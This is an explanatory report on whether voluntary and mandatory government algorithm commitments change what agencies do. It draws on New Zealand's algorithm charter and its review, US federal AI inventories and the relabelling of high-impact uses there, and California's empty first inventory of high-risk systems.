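# Do Voluntary Public-Sector Algorithm Commitments Change What Agencies Do?

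## What government algorithm commitments ask for and how to measure their effect

A government algorithm commitment is a stated undertaking about how public bodies will use algorithms and who will oversee them. "Algorithm" here covers any computing procedure that makes or supports a decision, from a scoring formula to a neural network. The commitment may be a pledge that an agency signs, an instruction from a central department or an act of parliament, but the demands are fairly similar. Agencies are expected to list their systems in a public register, assess the risks to people before using them, explain what part the systems play in decisions, and offer a way to challenge the results. In *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024) counted 75 active registers worldwide in November 2024, up from 69 in a draft that May. The count includes some registers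 run by universities and civil society groups. Companies that train the most capable AI models now make similar public promises about testing and disclosure, which raises the same question of whether the promise changes what the organisation does.

The New Zealand government's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* describes agencies using simple algorithms to standardise routine processes so that they share out scarce resources fairly. Agencies use more complex algorithms, according to the charter, to extract information from large data sets that human analysts could not easily find. The OECD's *Government automated-decision-making* lists uses including social benefits, university admissions and facial recognition. In Spain, electricity companies use a government application called BOSCO to determine whether a vulnerable customer qualifies for a discount, and the social security administration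 has used a predictive model since 2018 to prioritise appointments when managing sick leave.

Two failures did much to make such systems a public issue. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, pursued welfare recipients for false debts. A royal commission found it "neither fair nor legal", and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. In August 2020, exam authorities in all four UK nations used statistical models to award grades. After widespread public anger, all four reverted to the grades that schools had submitted, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*.

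The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* lists both episodes among the reasons for the UK's register standard of November 2021. The UK government also traced the standard to its data ethics advisers' review of bias in algorithmic decisions, which had recommended a mandatory duty of transparency. New Zealand's charter of July 2020 instead responded to a 2018 review, according to the New Zealand government's *Government algorithm transparency and accountability*. In Australia, after the Robodebt scheme had done its damage, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a law requiring departments to explain automated decisions in plain language and open their algorithms to independent experts, along with a body that could monitor and audit them.

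### Charters, orders and statutes

Agencies choose whether to sign a charter. New Zealand's charter lists 29 signatories. Each promises to assess the impact of decisions that its algorithms inform, and then to apply the charter's other commitments, such as those on bias, peer review and human oversight, as far as the risk warrants. The signatory rates that risk itself, using a matrix of the likelihood and severity of harm.

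A government can bind its own agencies by issuing an order without a vote in the legislature, and a later government can usually withdraw the order the same way. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official in charge of a programme to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured questionnaire on a system's likely effects on people, and to release the results before the system goes into production. In the United States, Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 required each federal agency to inventory its AI uses, except classified and sensitive ones.

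France's Digital Republic law of 2016 obliges public bodies to tell people when an individual decision about them rests on algorithmic processing, and obliges some of those bodies to publish the rules that define their main algorithms. Because this is a statute, a person affected by a breach can argue in court that the agency broke the law, whereas a breach of an internal order may leave them only a complaint to the department. Such laws covering government algorithms in general are rare. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions by Leslie and Selman, which found no country with disclosure standards for public-sector AI that were both comprehensive and legally enforceable.

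Orders and statutes are both mandates, which apply to an agency whether or not it agrees, but the consequences of ignoring a mandate vary. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares two compulsory registers. In China, a company that fails to file its algorithm with the regulator may be unable to deploy it. In the UK, central government bodies must publish records of their algorithmic tools, but no regulator reviews the records, a tool can go live without one, and there is no penalty for failing to publish. A British department that neglects this duty therefore faces about the same consequence as a New Zealand agency that neglects the charter, which is embarrassment if somebody notices. The comparison is limited because a state can block a private company more easily than one of its own ministries, and Pi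 and colleagues do not try to judge which register works better.

Canada's directive falls somewhere between. The Treasury Board may respond to a breach with any measure it considers appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allows, so a department cannot tell in advance whether it will face any consequences. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that departments submit a signed confirmation of compliance to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests that officials were not already sure departments were complying.

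Even without a penalty, a mandate still has advantages over a promise. Reluctant agencies cannot opt out, officials who want to do the work can cite the mandate when they ask for time and money, and a central department gets a list of bodies to follow up with. The UK provides some evidence for this. In 2025 the government promised to publish records of the in-scope tools that its departments had identified by March, and according to the OECD it did so by the end of the year, although there was no penalty for failing. A deadline and a central team that cared about it may have been enough to get the records published. It is much less clear whether they would be enough to make a department give up a system it likes.

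### From promise to effect

Seven steps lie between a commitment and any benefit to the public:

1. The agency signs, or a government orders it to take part.
2. It finds its systems, which is hard where separate teams buy software and build their own tools.
3. It decides which of those systems count under the commitment's wording.
4. It assesses the ones that count.
5. It publishes records of them.
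6. It changes or stops those that do harm.
7. Someone outside the team that runs the systems checks that the rest took place.

A system that drops out at one step seldom returns at the next, so losses accumulate. The early losses are the hardest to see, because a system nobody finds has no record or assessment, and probably nobody complains that the record is missing. In Amsterdam, two registers covering the same city differed widely when Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena looked in 2024. The city's own register held four systems, while the Dutch national register held 41 records for the city. Only two of the four also appeared in the national register, so neither list was complete.

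The sixth step matters most to the people a decision affects, and information alone does not bring it about. According to Australia's Prime Minister, who is from a rival party, ministers dismissed or ignored concerns about Robodebt for almost five years, though victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts raised them repeatedly. The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful. A register entry would have told the public that the scheme existed, but the people who could have stopped it had heard much more than that.

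### Four measures

Sign-up is the easiest thing to measure. Dividing the number of agencies listed on a charter's web page by the number that could have signed gives the share that were willing to make the commitment. This rate is uninformative for a mandate, which covers all eligible agencies from the first day.

The publication rate is harder to calculate. It is the number of records or documents that agencies have published, divided by the number they should have published. Usually only the first number is public, and the choice of the second can change the rate a great deal.

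Completeness covers whether an agency has filled in the information the commitment calls for and whether the entries are accurate. Outside readers can check for blank fields, but checking accuracy requires access to the system. Peljto and colleagues cite Nieuwenhuizen's study of the Dutch register, which found that only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights.

The hardest effect to measure is changed conduct, meaning that an agency altered, restricted, delayed, switched off or chose not to buy a system because of the commitment. Registers provide little evidence of it. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found 69 examples of registers that gave a system's name and 68 that described what it did, but none that recorded how far a system had met its objectives, whom it had helped or harmed, or whether officials had overturned decisions made with it.

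These measures can give very different results. In an invented example, a government's agencies run 200 systems covered by a commitment. They identify 120 of them, publish records for 60, assess 30 before use, and change 3.

| Invented example | Systems | Share of the 120 found | Share of the 200 in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 60 | 50% | 30% |
| Assessed before use | 30 | 25% | 15% |
| Altered | 3 | 2.5% | 1.5% |

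In this invented example, the agencies published 50% of the algorithms they found but only 30% of all 200. A minister would naturally quote the first figure and might do so in good faith, because in practice nobody knows the total. The agencies themselves decide how hard to look for the algorithms they report.

This makes the rate a bad target. Suppose agencies have found 120 systems and published records for 60 of them, a rate of 50%. If they search harder the next year and find 160 systems, with records for 64, the rate drops to 40% even though the public can read more records. If they instead narrow the definition so that only 80 of the original 120 systems count, including all 60 with records, the rate rises to 75% without any new records. Readers of a published rate therefore need to know who decided which systems to count and whether the set of systems has changed since the last report.

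The UK promise of 2025 has the same weakness. It covered tools that departments had "identified" as in scope by March, and it left out the public bodies attached to those departments. The register held 125 records when the OECD described the result. The government may well have kept its promise in full, but neither that nor the number of records shows how many tools the departments had missed. Estimating that would need another source, such as an auditor with access to the departments or a search through their contracts.

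Neither 50% nor 30% measures a change in what agencies do, because all 60 records could accurately describe systems that run exactly as they did before. The 3 altered systems seem to be better evidence of change, but they don't yet show that the commitment caused it.

### What agencies would have done anyway

The effect of a commitment is the difference between what agencies did under it and what the same agencies would have done without it. Researchers can observe only the first. In the invented example, the agencies altered 3 systems. If they would have altered 2 of those anyway, because a supplier withdrew a product or a newspaper ran a story, the commitment accounts for 1 change, and if they would have altered all 3, it accounts for none. The effect could also be negative. Critics cited by Peljto and colleagues worry that registers create a false sense of oversight. If managers see a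 tidy record and assume somebody has already dealt with a problem, they may fix fewer systems than they would have without the commitment.

Agencies sometimes change systems without such a commitment. The UK authorities abandoned calculated exam grades because of public anger in August 2020, fifteen months before the country had a transparency standard. If the standard had already existed, the reversal might have been mistakenly counted among its successes.

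Comparing agencies that signed a charter with agencies that declined can overstate the charter's effect, because the signatories may already have been more careful. Comparing the same agencies before and after a commitment avoids this problem, but court rulings, budgets, technology and press attention also change over the same years, which makes the commitment's effect hard to isolate.

A staggered start is more promising. If a government requires some agencies to comply a year before others, and the order is unrelated to how careful the agencies are, the later group shows roughly what the earlier group would have done without the requirement. A researcher can then compare how much each group's conduct changed over that year. This only works if someone recorded the state of both groups' systems before the first deadline, and publication counts cannot replace that record.

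Where no such comparison exists, the best evidence is often a single case in which minutes or emails record an agency dropping a feature and giving the assessment as its reason. Such cases show that a commitment can change what an agency does, but not how often this happens, particularly when the agency chooses which cases to publicise.

Counting altered systems can also miss real effects. Nieuwenhuizen's Dutch study found that registering a system made civil servants think about whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Some of that thinking may lead an official to rewrite a specification or drop an idea before there is any system to register, and the 3 in the example would not include those changes. A low count is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it looks, though it is not evidence of success either. An agency that claims a hidden effect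 should be able to produce some of the abandoned plans.

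## Signing a voluntary charter: New Zealand

New Zealand's charter is voluntary largely because agencies did not want anything stronger. Officials examined how fourteen agencies used algorithms in 2018, and in June 2019 they gave the Minister of Statistics four options. These included a mandated action plan, which ministers would have directed departments to carry out, and a charter that agencies could choose to sign. According to the officials' briefing, data.govt.nz's *Commissioning the work*, the mandated plan scored higher against their criteria, but agencies had "limited appetite" for it. It would also have needed Cabinet's agreement and a lot of staff time, whereas existing staff could deliver a charter. The officials recommended the charter, along with a programme to build the skills and ethics of government data analysts. Ministers endorsed the recommendation, according to Stats NZ's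 *Report to the Minister of Statistics*.

The officials warned that progress under a charter would be hard to monitor, that any success would be hard to attribute to it, and that agencies might apply it to varying extents. They also considered an independent regulator, which a report from the Law Foundation and the University of Otago had just recommended, but set the idea aside until the government had more experience on which to base regulation.

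### Six commitments and no penalty

Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, launched the charter in July 2020. Signatories make six commitments:

1. Transparency: explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions, for example through plain English documentation.
2. Partnership: build a Māori perspective into the development and use of algorithms, consistent with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.
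3. People: identify and engage the communities with an interest in an algorithm, and consult those it affects.
4. Data: understand the limits of the data, and identify and manage bias.
5. Privacy, ethics and human rights: have peers review algorithms regularly for unintended consequences, and act on what they find.
6. Human oversight: name a contact for public enquiries, offer a way to challenge or appeal decisions, and explain the part that humans play in them.

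An outsider could check whether an agency has kept a few of the charter's commitments, such as naming a contact. Most are harder to check because the charter does not specify how much bias is acceptable or how often a "regular" review should happen.

The charter's signing form has spaces for the chief executive, the chief privacy officer and the senior manager responsible for algorithms, which ties the promise to particular people. But the charter is not legally binding, carries no sanctions and has no formal process for monitoring compliance, according to the terms of reference for the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), an independent review by the consultancy Taylor Fry. Stats NZ wrote the charter but has no formal role in overseeing it.

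### Agencies rate their own risk

A signatory must apply the commitments only to its high-risk algorithms. It rates the risk of each algorithm by judging how likely an unintended harm is (improbable, occasional or probable) and how large the impact would be (low, moderate or high). The charter "could" apply if the rating is low, "should" apply if it is moderate and "must" apply if it is high.

Each agency rates the risk of its own algorithms, and the rating determines whether it has any firm obligation. Some agencies told Taylor Fry that this made the matrix too easy to "game". When agencies shared case studies, some thought the owner of a key algorithm had underestimated its risk. The reviewers attributed this to differing interpretations of the matrix and reported no proven case of manipulation. An honest official could easily rate an algorithm too low, because the matrix counts direct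 effects on people but omits others, such as influence on wider social policy. Some signatories had stopped using the matrix, or never started, and relied on their own risk tools. Agencies suggested making the ratings more independent.

The matrix partly takes the place of a definition. The New Zealand government chose not to define "algorithm" in the charter, reasoning that a simple formula can do as much harm as a complex model, depending on where an agency uses it. The rating filters out most of the everyday business rules that agencies apply. The government's reasoning is sensible, but agencies still have to decide which processes to rate. Some had hundreds, and staff were unsure whether to count efficiency tools, single business rules or models that inform funding policy but are never applied to individual cases. The reviewers still advised leaving the term undefined and adding more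 examples, since a fixed definition might exclude some algorithms by accident.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Twenty-one agencies signed at the launch, according to GovTech Review's *New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter*. By the December 2021 review there were 27, which Taylor Fry described as more than half of government departments, including the most significant users of data. RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* reported 28 in September 2022, and the New Zealand government reported 29 in July 2023. Its list still had 29 names in June 2026, so most of the growth came in the first eighteen months.

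The total counts all signatories equally, though keeping the charter takes much more work for some than for others. Twelve of the 27, including the Ministry for Women and the Education Review Office, made little or no use of algorithms, so the reviewers sent them questionnaires instead of interviewing them. Such agencies can keep the promise with almost no effort, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether the charter can bind anyone.

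The reviewers interviewed the fourteen agencies most likely to have high-risk algorithms, which are a harder test of the charter. Thirteen had signed, a strong result for a voluntary scheme. The other was a sophisticated user of algorithms that understood the charter's importance and was thinking about joining, but doubted that it had the resources to comply. The reviewers did not name it, but the most likely candidate is the New Zealand Customs Service, the only one of the fourteen missing from the 2026 list of signatories.

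Taylor Fry suspected that this agency had misread parts of the charter and overestimated the work involved, but acknowledged that the agency, as an experienced user, was better placed than most to judge. Most signatories reported no significant burden, but few had started the most demanding parts. An agency that intends to keep its commitments has more reason to estimate the work first. If this agency did so, it may have left because it took the charter seriously, and several more might leave a stricter one.

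When researchers compare signatories with other agencies, self-selection usually makes a charter look more effective than it is. In New Zealand, a careful agency may have chosen not to sign, which would make the charter look less effective. One case is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

Some other agencies had not signed because they had agreed with Stats NZ that their use of algorithms was low risk. Others had never heard of the charter, perhaps because the people Stats NZ first approached had moved on. The reviewers suggested contacting such agencies every year.

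### What the first-year review found

Two Taylor Fry consultants held 25 interviews of about an hour each with the fourteen agencies (one of them twice) and ten outside experts. They also sent questionnaires to other signatories and to eighteen agencies that had not signed, and read internal and public documents. They did not test any algorithms, so the findings depend mostly on what officials told them about their own agencies.

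Stats NZ commissioned the review and excluded the charter's wording, voluntary nature and restriction to the public sector from its scope. The charter's outcomes and value for money were also out of scope because it was considered too new. These limits excluded the questions of whether a mandatory charter would have worked better and whether anyone outside government was better off, which matter most for judging a voluntary charter.

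Most signatories had changed something. The most common response was a stocktake, in which an agency lists its algorithms and rates their risk. Some agencies set up ethics committees or hired staff, and some questioned suppliers more closely about how their models worked. The Ministry of Justice published a list of its operational algorithms, with the purpose, users and risk rating of each. New Zealand Police commissioned a stocktake, published it and used it to write a policy for governing algorithms.

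A few of the changes affected the systems themselves. Some agencies chose a simpler, less accurate model over a complex one to meet the human oversight commitment. Counting publications would not capture this kind of change. However, Taylor Fry did not say how many cases there were or name the agencies. A less accurate model is also not obviously better for the people it affects, because officials can explain its decisions more easily but more of those decisions are wrong.

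Beyond that, signatories had made little progress. Few had applied specific commitments to specific algorithms, and most had yet to address how to identify and manage bias. Several lacked the expertise to measure it. Experts told the reviewers that New Zealanders had very little opportunity for redress when an algorithm had informed a decision about them, although the charter promises a channel for challenge or appeal.

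Agencies already worked under several overlapping policies on privacy and data ethics, and some had folded the charter into them. The reviewers found it "not always clear whether changes in agencies' practice" came from the charter or belonged to this wider effort "and would have occurred anyway". They were more confident about the online lists of algorithms, most of which they thought agencies would not have published without the charter's influence. That seems reasonable, because the Ministry of Justice's list uses the charter's own risk matrix, whereas any of several policies could explain a new ethics committee.

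*Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use*, an Open Government Partnership web page on New Zealand's later promise to improve the charter, describes the charter as influential in changing practice. It credits the charter with agencies' move towards publishing their algorithms, without mentioning the doubt about whether the charter caused such changes.

### From recommendations to toolkit

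*Lessons learned one year on* (Stoner, 2022) reports that the government took about nine months to release the review. RNZ reported that there was no plan to act on it at that point. The plan came through the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments publish action plans and accept independent assessment of the results. New Zealand's December 2022 action plan set three milestones: a forum where signatories could share experience, a plan for the review's main recommendations, and tools to help agencies comply.

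Taylor Fry had scored each recommendation out of five for importance and for ease. Comparing those scores with what had happened by the end of 2025 suggests that ease mattered more than importance.

| Recommendation | Importance | Ease | State at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for signatories | 5 | 4 | Running since 2023 |
| More detailed risk assessment tool | 3 | 3 | Released December 2023 |
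| Detailed guide to measuring bias | 5 | 2 | One ministry's guide, last updated in October 2021 |
| Public register, updated yearly | 4 | 2 | Central AI register planned by 2027 |
| Oversight body | 4 | 1 | None |

The most substantial product was the Algorithm Impact Assessment toolkit, a set of forms. An agency first completes a short screening form, Stats NZ's *Algorithm Threshold Assessment Questionnaire*, on which it must name an author, a business owner, an executive sponsor and an approver. If they find the project low risk, they can stop there. If they find material risks, they go on to a longer assessment, which, according to Stats NZ's *AIA user guide*, covers subjects including governance, unfair outcomes, security and community engagement. This improves on the matrix because a named official has to approve the decision that a system needs no further scrutiny, although that official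 still works for the agency that wants the system.

Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* (2025) rated the commitment's potential as modest, its completion as substantial and its early results as moderate. It was one of only three of the plan's eight commitments to be substantially or fully completed. But its milestones concerned help for agencies, and a government can complete them even if no agency uses the help. In the same report, Stats NZ said that as of June 2025, when the toolkit was eighteen months old, it knew of no agency that had published a completed impact assessment, although it recommends publication for higher-risk algorithms. Agencies may have completed assessments without publishing them, so the number completed is unknown.

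Money was part of the problem. The Public Service Commission acknowledged in its *Fourth National Action Plan Progress Report* (2024) that Stats NZ lacked the resources to carry out the review's remaining recommendations. Spending cuts following the change of government in late 2023 had slowed several of the plan's commitments. A voluntary scheme is vulnerable to such cuts because no statute requires anyone to fund it.

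### Hospital waiting lists outside the charter

The charter might have mattered at Health New Zealand, the agency that runs public hospitals. Hospitals in Auckland, Northland and the Southern district used scoring tools to order their waiting lists for planned care. The tools gave patients points for factors including clinical priority, time waited, ethnic group and neighbourhood deprivation, to reduce known inequities in waiting times. In Auckland, the hospital booked patients once their scores reached a threshold. Staff could override the tools.

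An expert panel examined both tools for Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024). The developers had not documented their work, and they had based the weights on staff knowledge and opinion rather than local data. The governance groups appeared not to have considered the legal, ethical or public transparency implications. The panel found no evidence of harm, but it could not tell whether the tools had reduced inequities, because hospitals had introduced other measures at the same time and had not collected the data needed to separate the effects.

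Several of the charter's commitments address these failings, but they did not apply to Health New Zealand, which had not signed the charter, although the Ministry of Health had. Health New Zealand's *Appendix 8* (2024) summarises the charter as principles that could still guide the organisation. Signing might not have prevented the problem, since few signatories had reviewed individual algorithms by 2021, but critics could have cited the commitments Health New Zealand had made.

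Health New Zealand then abandoned the tools. The panel had advised hospitals to keep using them while developers improved them, but the agency told RNZ (2024) that it wanted "a fundamental relook". Little of this decision can be attributed to the charter. The agency's chief executive had ordered the evaluation, the panel mainly used ordinary public health methods, and the health minister had already argued publicly that clinical decisions should be based first on health need.

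### The charter in 2026

Nobody has withdrawn the charter, but central policy now focuses on AI. The tax department still describes how it works with the charter, and its AI governance follows guidance from the Government Chief Digital Officer, who leads AI policy for the public service, according to the same New Zealand government page. That office has issued a Public Service AI Framework and guidance on generative AI. In January 2026 the government announced a two-year programme to "accelerate the uptake of AI" (Alvaro, 2026, *New Zealand unveils AI efficiency program for public service industry*). In June 2026 the charter's own page still described Stats NZ as "now commencing work" on the 2021 review, although Stats NZ had published a plan for it in 2023.

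That review is the only evaluation of the charter listed there. A later white paper from Victoria University of Wellington, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen's *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, found no public sign that the government had considered an oversight body. An expert panel advises the Chief Digital Officer on AI, but it has no oversight powers. The paper also notes that Canada reviewed its directive four times over the same period.

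The register may differ from the one the reviewers wanted. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027* includes a central repository of AI registries, described as a hub for agencies to share resources. That could help officials without showing the public anything. The government probably has enough information for a public register, since 70 government organisations reported 272 uses of AI in one of the Chief Digital Officer's surveys.

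Meanwhile, the public has to check each agency separately for information about its algorithms. In December 2025, Bocacao and colleagues searched every signatory's website for the word "algorithm" and found only one agency-wide list that an agency had compiled itself, the Ministry of Justice's. A one-word search can miss documents, and the charter does not strictly require a list. Still, more than five years after the charter's launch, the only such list found came from the ministry whose list reviewers had singled out as an example in 2021.

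## Deciding which systems count

New Zealand left "algorithm" undefined and let each agency rate its own risk. The United States wrote detailed definitions and exclusions, which its agencies apply to thousands of AI uses every year. A system can still end up outside the commitment even when every official follows the rules.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, imposes two main duties. Agencies must list their AI uses in a yearly inventory, and they must apply minimum risk practices, such as testing, an impact assessment and a route of appeal, to the uses they classify as high-impact. OMB set these duties out in a memorandum of April 2025, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* added the details of the inventory. Together they leave a system six ways out of one duty or both:

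1. It is not AI. OMB excludes any system that follows only rules written by people. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts by spreading a year's income evenly over fortnights, which is simple arithmetic, so this definition would probably have missed it.
2. It belongs to an exempt body or function. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not list individual uses, and other agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system. Some people who commented on OMB's draft of the 2024 rules feared that even a trivial security purpose would exempt a system, according to OMB (2024).
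3. It is research. Agencies omit basic and applied research unless it aims to produce a tool for their own use, already influences decisions about individuals, or has an agreed move into operations.
4. It is a common commercial tool. An agency can report 20 everyday tasks, such as drafting documents or generating code, once for the whole organisation.
5. It is a pilot. A small, short trial can skip the minimum practices if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it, although the agency should still apply them where practicable.
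6. It informs a decision without being a "principal basis" for it. The agency can then classify the use as not high-impact, even if the decision concerns someone's benefits or liberty.

Most of these exclusions have an obvious justification. The sixth is the hardest to apply because someone at the agency has to judge how much a decision depends on a machine's output. When agencies are unsure whether to list a use, OMB tells them to "err on the side of inclusion."

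### The "principal basis" test in 2024 and 2025

OMB's March 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the Biden administration's rules and had two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting. A year later, the Trump administration merged them into one, high-impact. Accounts differ on whether the merger also narrowed the test. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes a change from uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes to uses that are "the principal basis" for them. An earlier Brookings article, however, presented the new memorandum as broadly continuous with the old one.

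Each reading captures part of the change:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects | The same |
| Purposes presumed to qualify | Listed purposes where AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | Listed purposes where AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action |
| Who can overturn the presumption | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the task | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
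| What that person must produce | A risk assessment specific to the system and its context | Written documentation |

The definition already depended on whether a tool's output was "a principal basis" for a decision in 2024, and a decision can have more than one, but the presumption has since narrowed. If a tool scores benefit claims for fraud and a caseworker makes the final decision, the score significantly influences the outcome. In 2024 that was enough to require the agency to presume that the tool was rights-impacting until its Chief AI Officer had assessed the risk and concluded otherwise. Under the 2025 wording, the presumption applies only if the score is a principal basis for the decision, which is the question the 2024 presumption settled provisionally. An agency could properly reach the same answer in both years, but it now takes less work to conclude that the tool falls outside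 the definition.

The 2025 list also no longer names election integrity, emotion detection or the detection of student cheating, though such uses can still meet the definition. The definition no longer includes environmental damage, which counted as a safety impact in 2024.

Every version of the test is hard to apply. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis. She thought it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That broader test would also cover far more systems.

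The clearest official attempt to explain the test concerns hiring, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* by Kupor (2026), director of the government's personnel office. If AI summarises an application, and an official then reads the application itself and justifies the decision from it, the AI is generally not a principal basis for the decision. If officials merely approve the AI's conclusion, the AI is a principal basis, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

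This distinction is sensible, but it depends on how carefully officials read applications on an ordinary day, which an agency has to predict if it classifies a tool before using it. The inventory gives outsiders little help in checking that prediction, because the 2025 form dropped a 2024 question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

### Uses that lost the label

Two research teams traced what happened to the uses that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the flagged uses, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight other uses gained the high-impact label for the first time. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

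Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked the releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which held 710, 2,133 and 3,611 entries. They found 272 flagged uses from 2024 that also appeared in 2025. Of these, 228 were listed as high-impact, 16 as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", and 28 as not high-impact. Agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for the 44 uses outside the new high-impact category.

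| | Brookings | Das and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged uses matched across 2024 and 2025 | 207 | 272 |
| Kept an equivalent label | 175 (85%) | 228 (84%) |
| Lost it | 32 (15%) | 44 (16%) |

The counts differ mainly because of how systems were matched. Agencies often rename their systems, and the 2024 file had no identifiers. Das and colleagues first looked for identical identifiers and titles, and for titles that began with the other year's title. They then scored the remaining pairs on the similarity of their titles, descriptions and bureaus, and one of them reviewed the most likely matches by hand. This produced 1,332 matches between the two years and more flagged uses of both kinds. The rates are nearly the same, so a figure of about one in six is fairly reliable for uses that can be traced.

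Brookings counted 351 flagged uses in 2024, and about 80 of them have no match even in the larger study. Agencies had probably already retired some of these, and may have renamed, merged or dropped others. If all the unmatched uses had lost the label, the share of flagged uses that lost it would be 35% instead of 16%. That is unlikely, but the published files don't rule it out.

Most of the 44 entries gave either no reason for the change or a template sentence, partly because of how the form worked. An agency had to justify calling a use "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". It could choose plain "not high-impact" without giving a reason, and this was also the quickest way to avoid the risk questions. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses they labeled this way, including all of those at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

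This does not prove that the 44 decisions were wrong. Das and colleagues studied what agencies published, not how they used the systems, and cautious officials may have flagged too many systems in 2024. Readers cannot tell from the published material whether a given decision was a correction or an evasion.

### Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be

The 2025 inventory has 110 entries in the presumed-but-not category, including the 16 that moved there and others that were new or unflagged in 2024. Agencies gave written justifications for 109 of them, but Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, restating OMB's definition and adding that the use did not meet it.

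Other agencies came closer to giving reasons. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that staff could use one tool's results only as investigative leads, but did not explain how analysts weigh a match. For facial matching at airline check-in, the reason given was that travellers could choose not to use it. The Department of Energy wrote that several uses were still in development and that it had not determined their impact, which is a reason to wait but doesn't show that the impact is low.

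If an agency has 32 similar search tools, the same reason may apply to all of them. But the Department of Justice's uses were not all alike, and its labels were inconsistent. The department labeled LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product, rights-impacting in 2024. In 2025, it described the same outputs but moved the product to the presumed-but-not category with the standard sentence. PATTERN, which scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appeared twice in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

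Agencies also kept changing the labels after publication. Several removed the high-impact label from some uses around April 2026, when the minimum practices became due.

### Counts that move by themselves

The federal inventory grew 69% between 2024 and 2025, from 2,133 entries to 3,611. Some news outlets reported that the total more than doubled, which would require a 2024 figure of about 1,800 or less. Even 69% overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI.

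NASA went from 18 entries to 425. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much, and that the agency had started including research uses after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 list. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the growth. Entries from the rest of the government grew by about 51%, and some of that probably also came from fuller reporting. The Department of Energy's total has gone up, down and up again since 2023, and the department attributed the first rise to clearer rules on what counted as research.

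Changes like these distort shares as well as totals. Flagged uses fell from 16.5% of the inventory in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, although their number rose from 351 to 445. Part of the fall comes from the hundreds of NASA entries, almost none of them high-impact. Without them, the high-impact share for 2025 is close to 14%. A critic could cite the falling share as evidence that agencies were avoiding scrutiny, and a minister could cite the rising number as evidence that they weren't, but neither figure gives much information about any particular system.

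The count is lower because agencies can report everyday uses of commercial tools collectively. In a separate file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, so the 3,611 entries leave out much of the AI that federal staff use most. Agencies must still list a commercial tool individually if they judge its use to be high-impact, so this exclusion also depends on their judgment.

### California's inventory of nothing

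A broader test does not help much if nobody checks agencies' answers. A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies. The definition covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including those on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. A tool counts even if it only assists a decision, which is a much lower bar than being a principal basis for it.

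In California's first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, 198 of 204 agencies replied and none reported any, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the state used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend. The corrections department had used one such program, COMPAS, for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), and a fraud detection system at the employment department had paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020. Both departments had replied to the survey.

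According to a commentary in CalMatters (2026), its writers requested the data behind the report and received a spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency and no sign that the technology department had asked anything further.

The second inventory, published in June 2026, listed six systems in use, one in development and one abandoned trial. They included COMPAS and two other corrections tools, an unemployment fraud detector, and exam-monitoring and AI-writing detection software at the state university. Some of these had been in use for years, so the rise from zero to six mostly reflects better answers rather than new systems.

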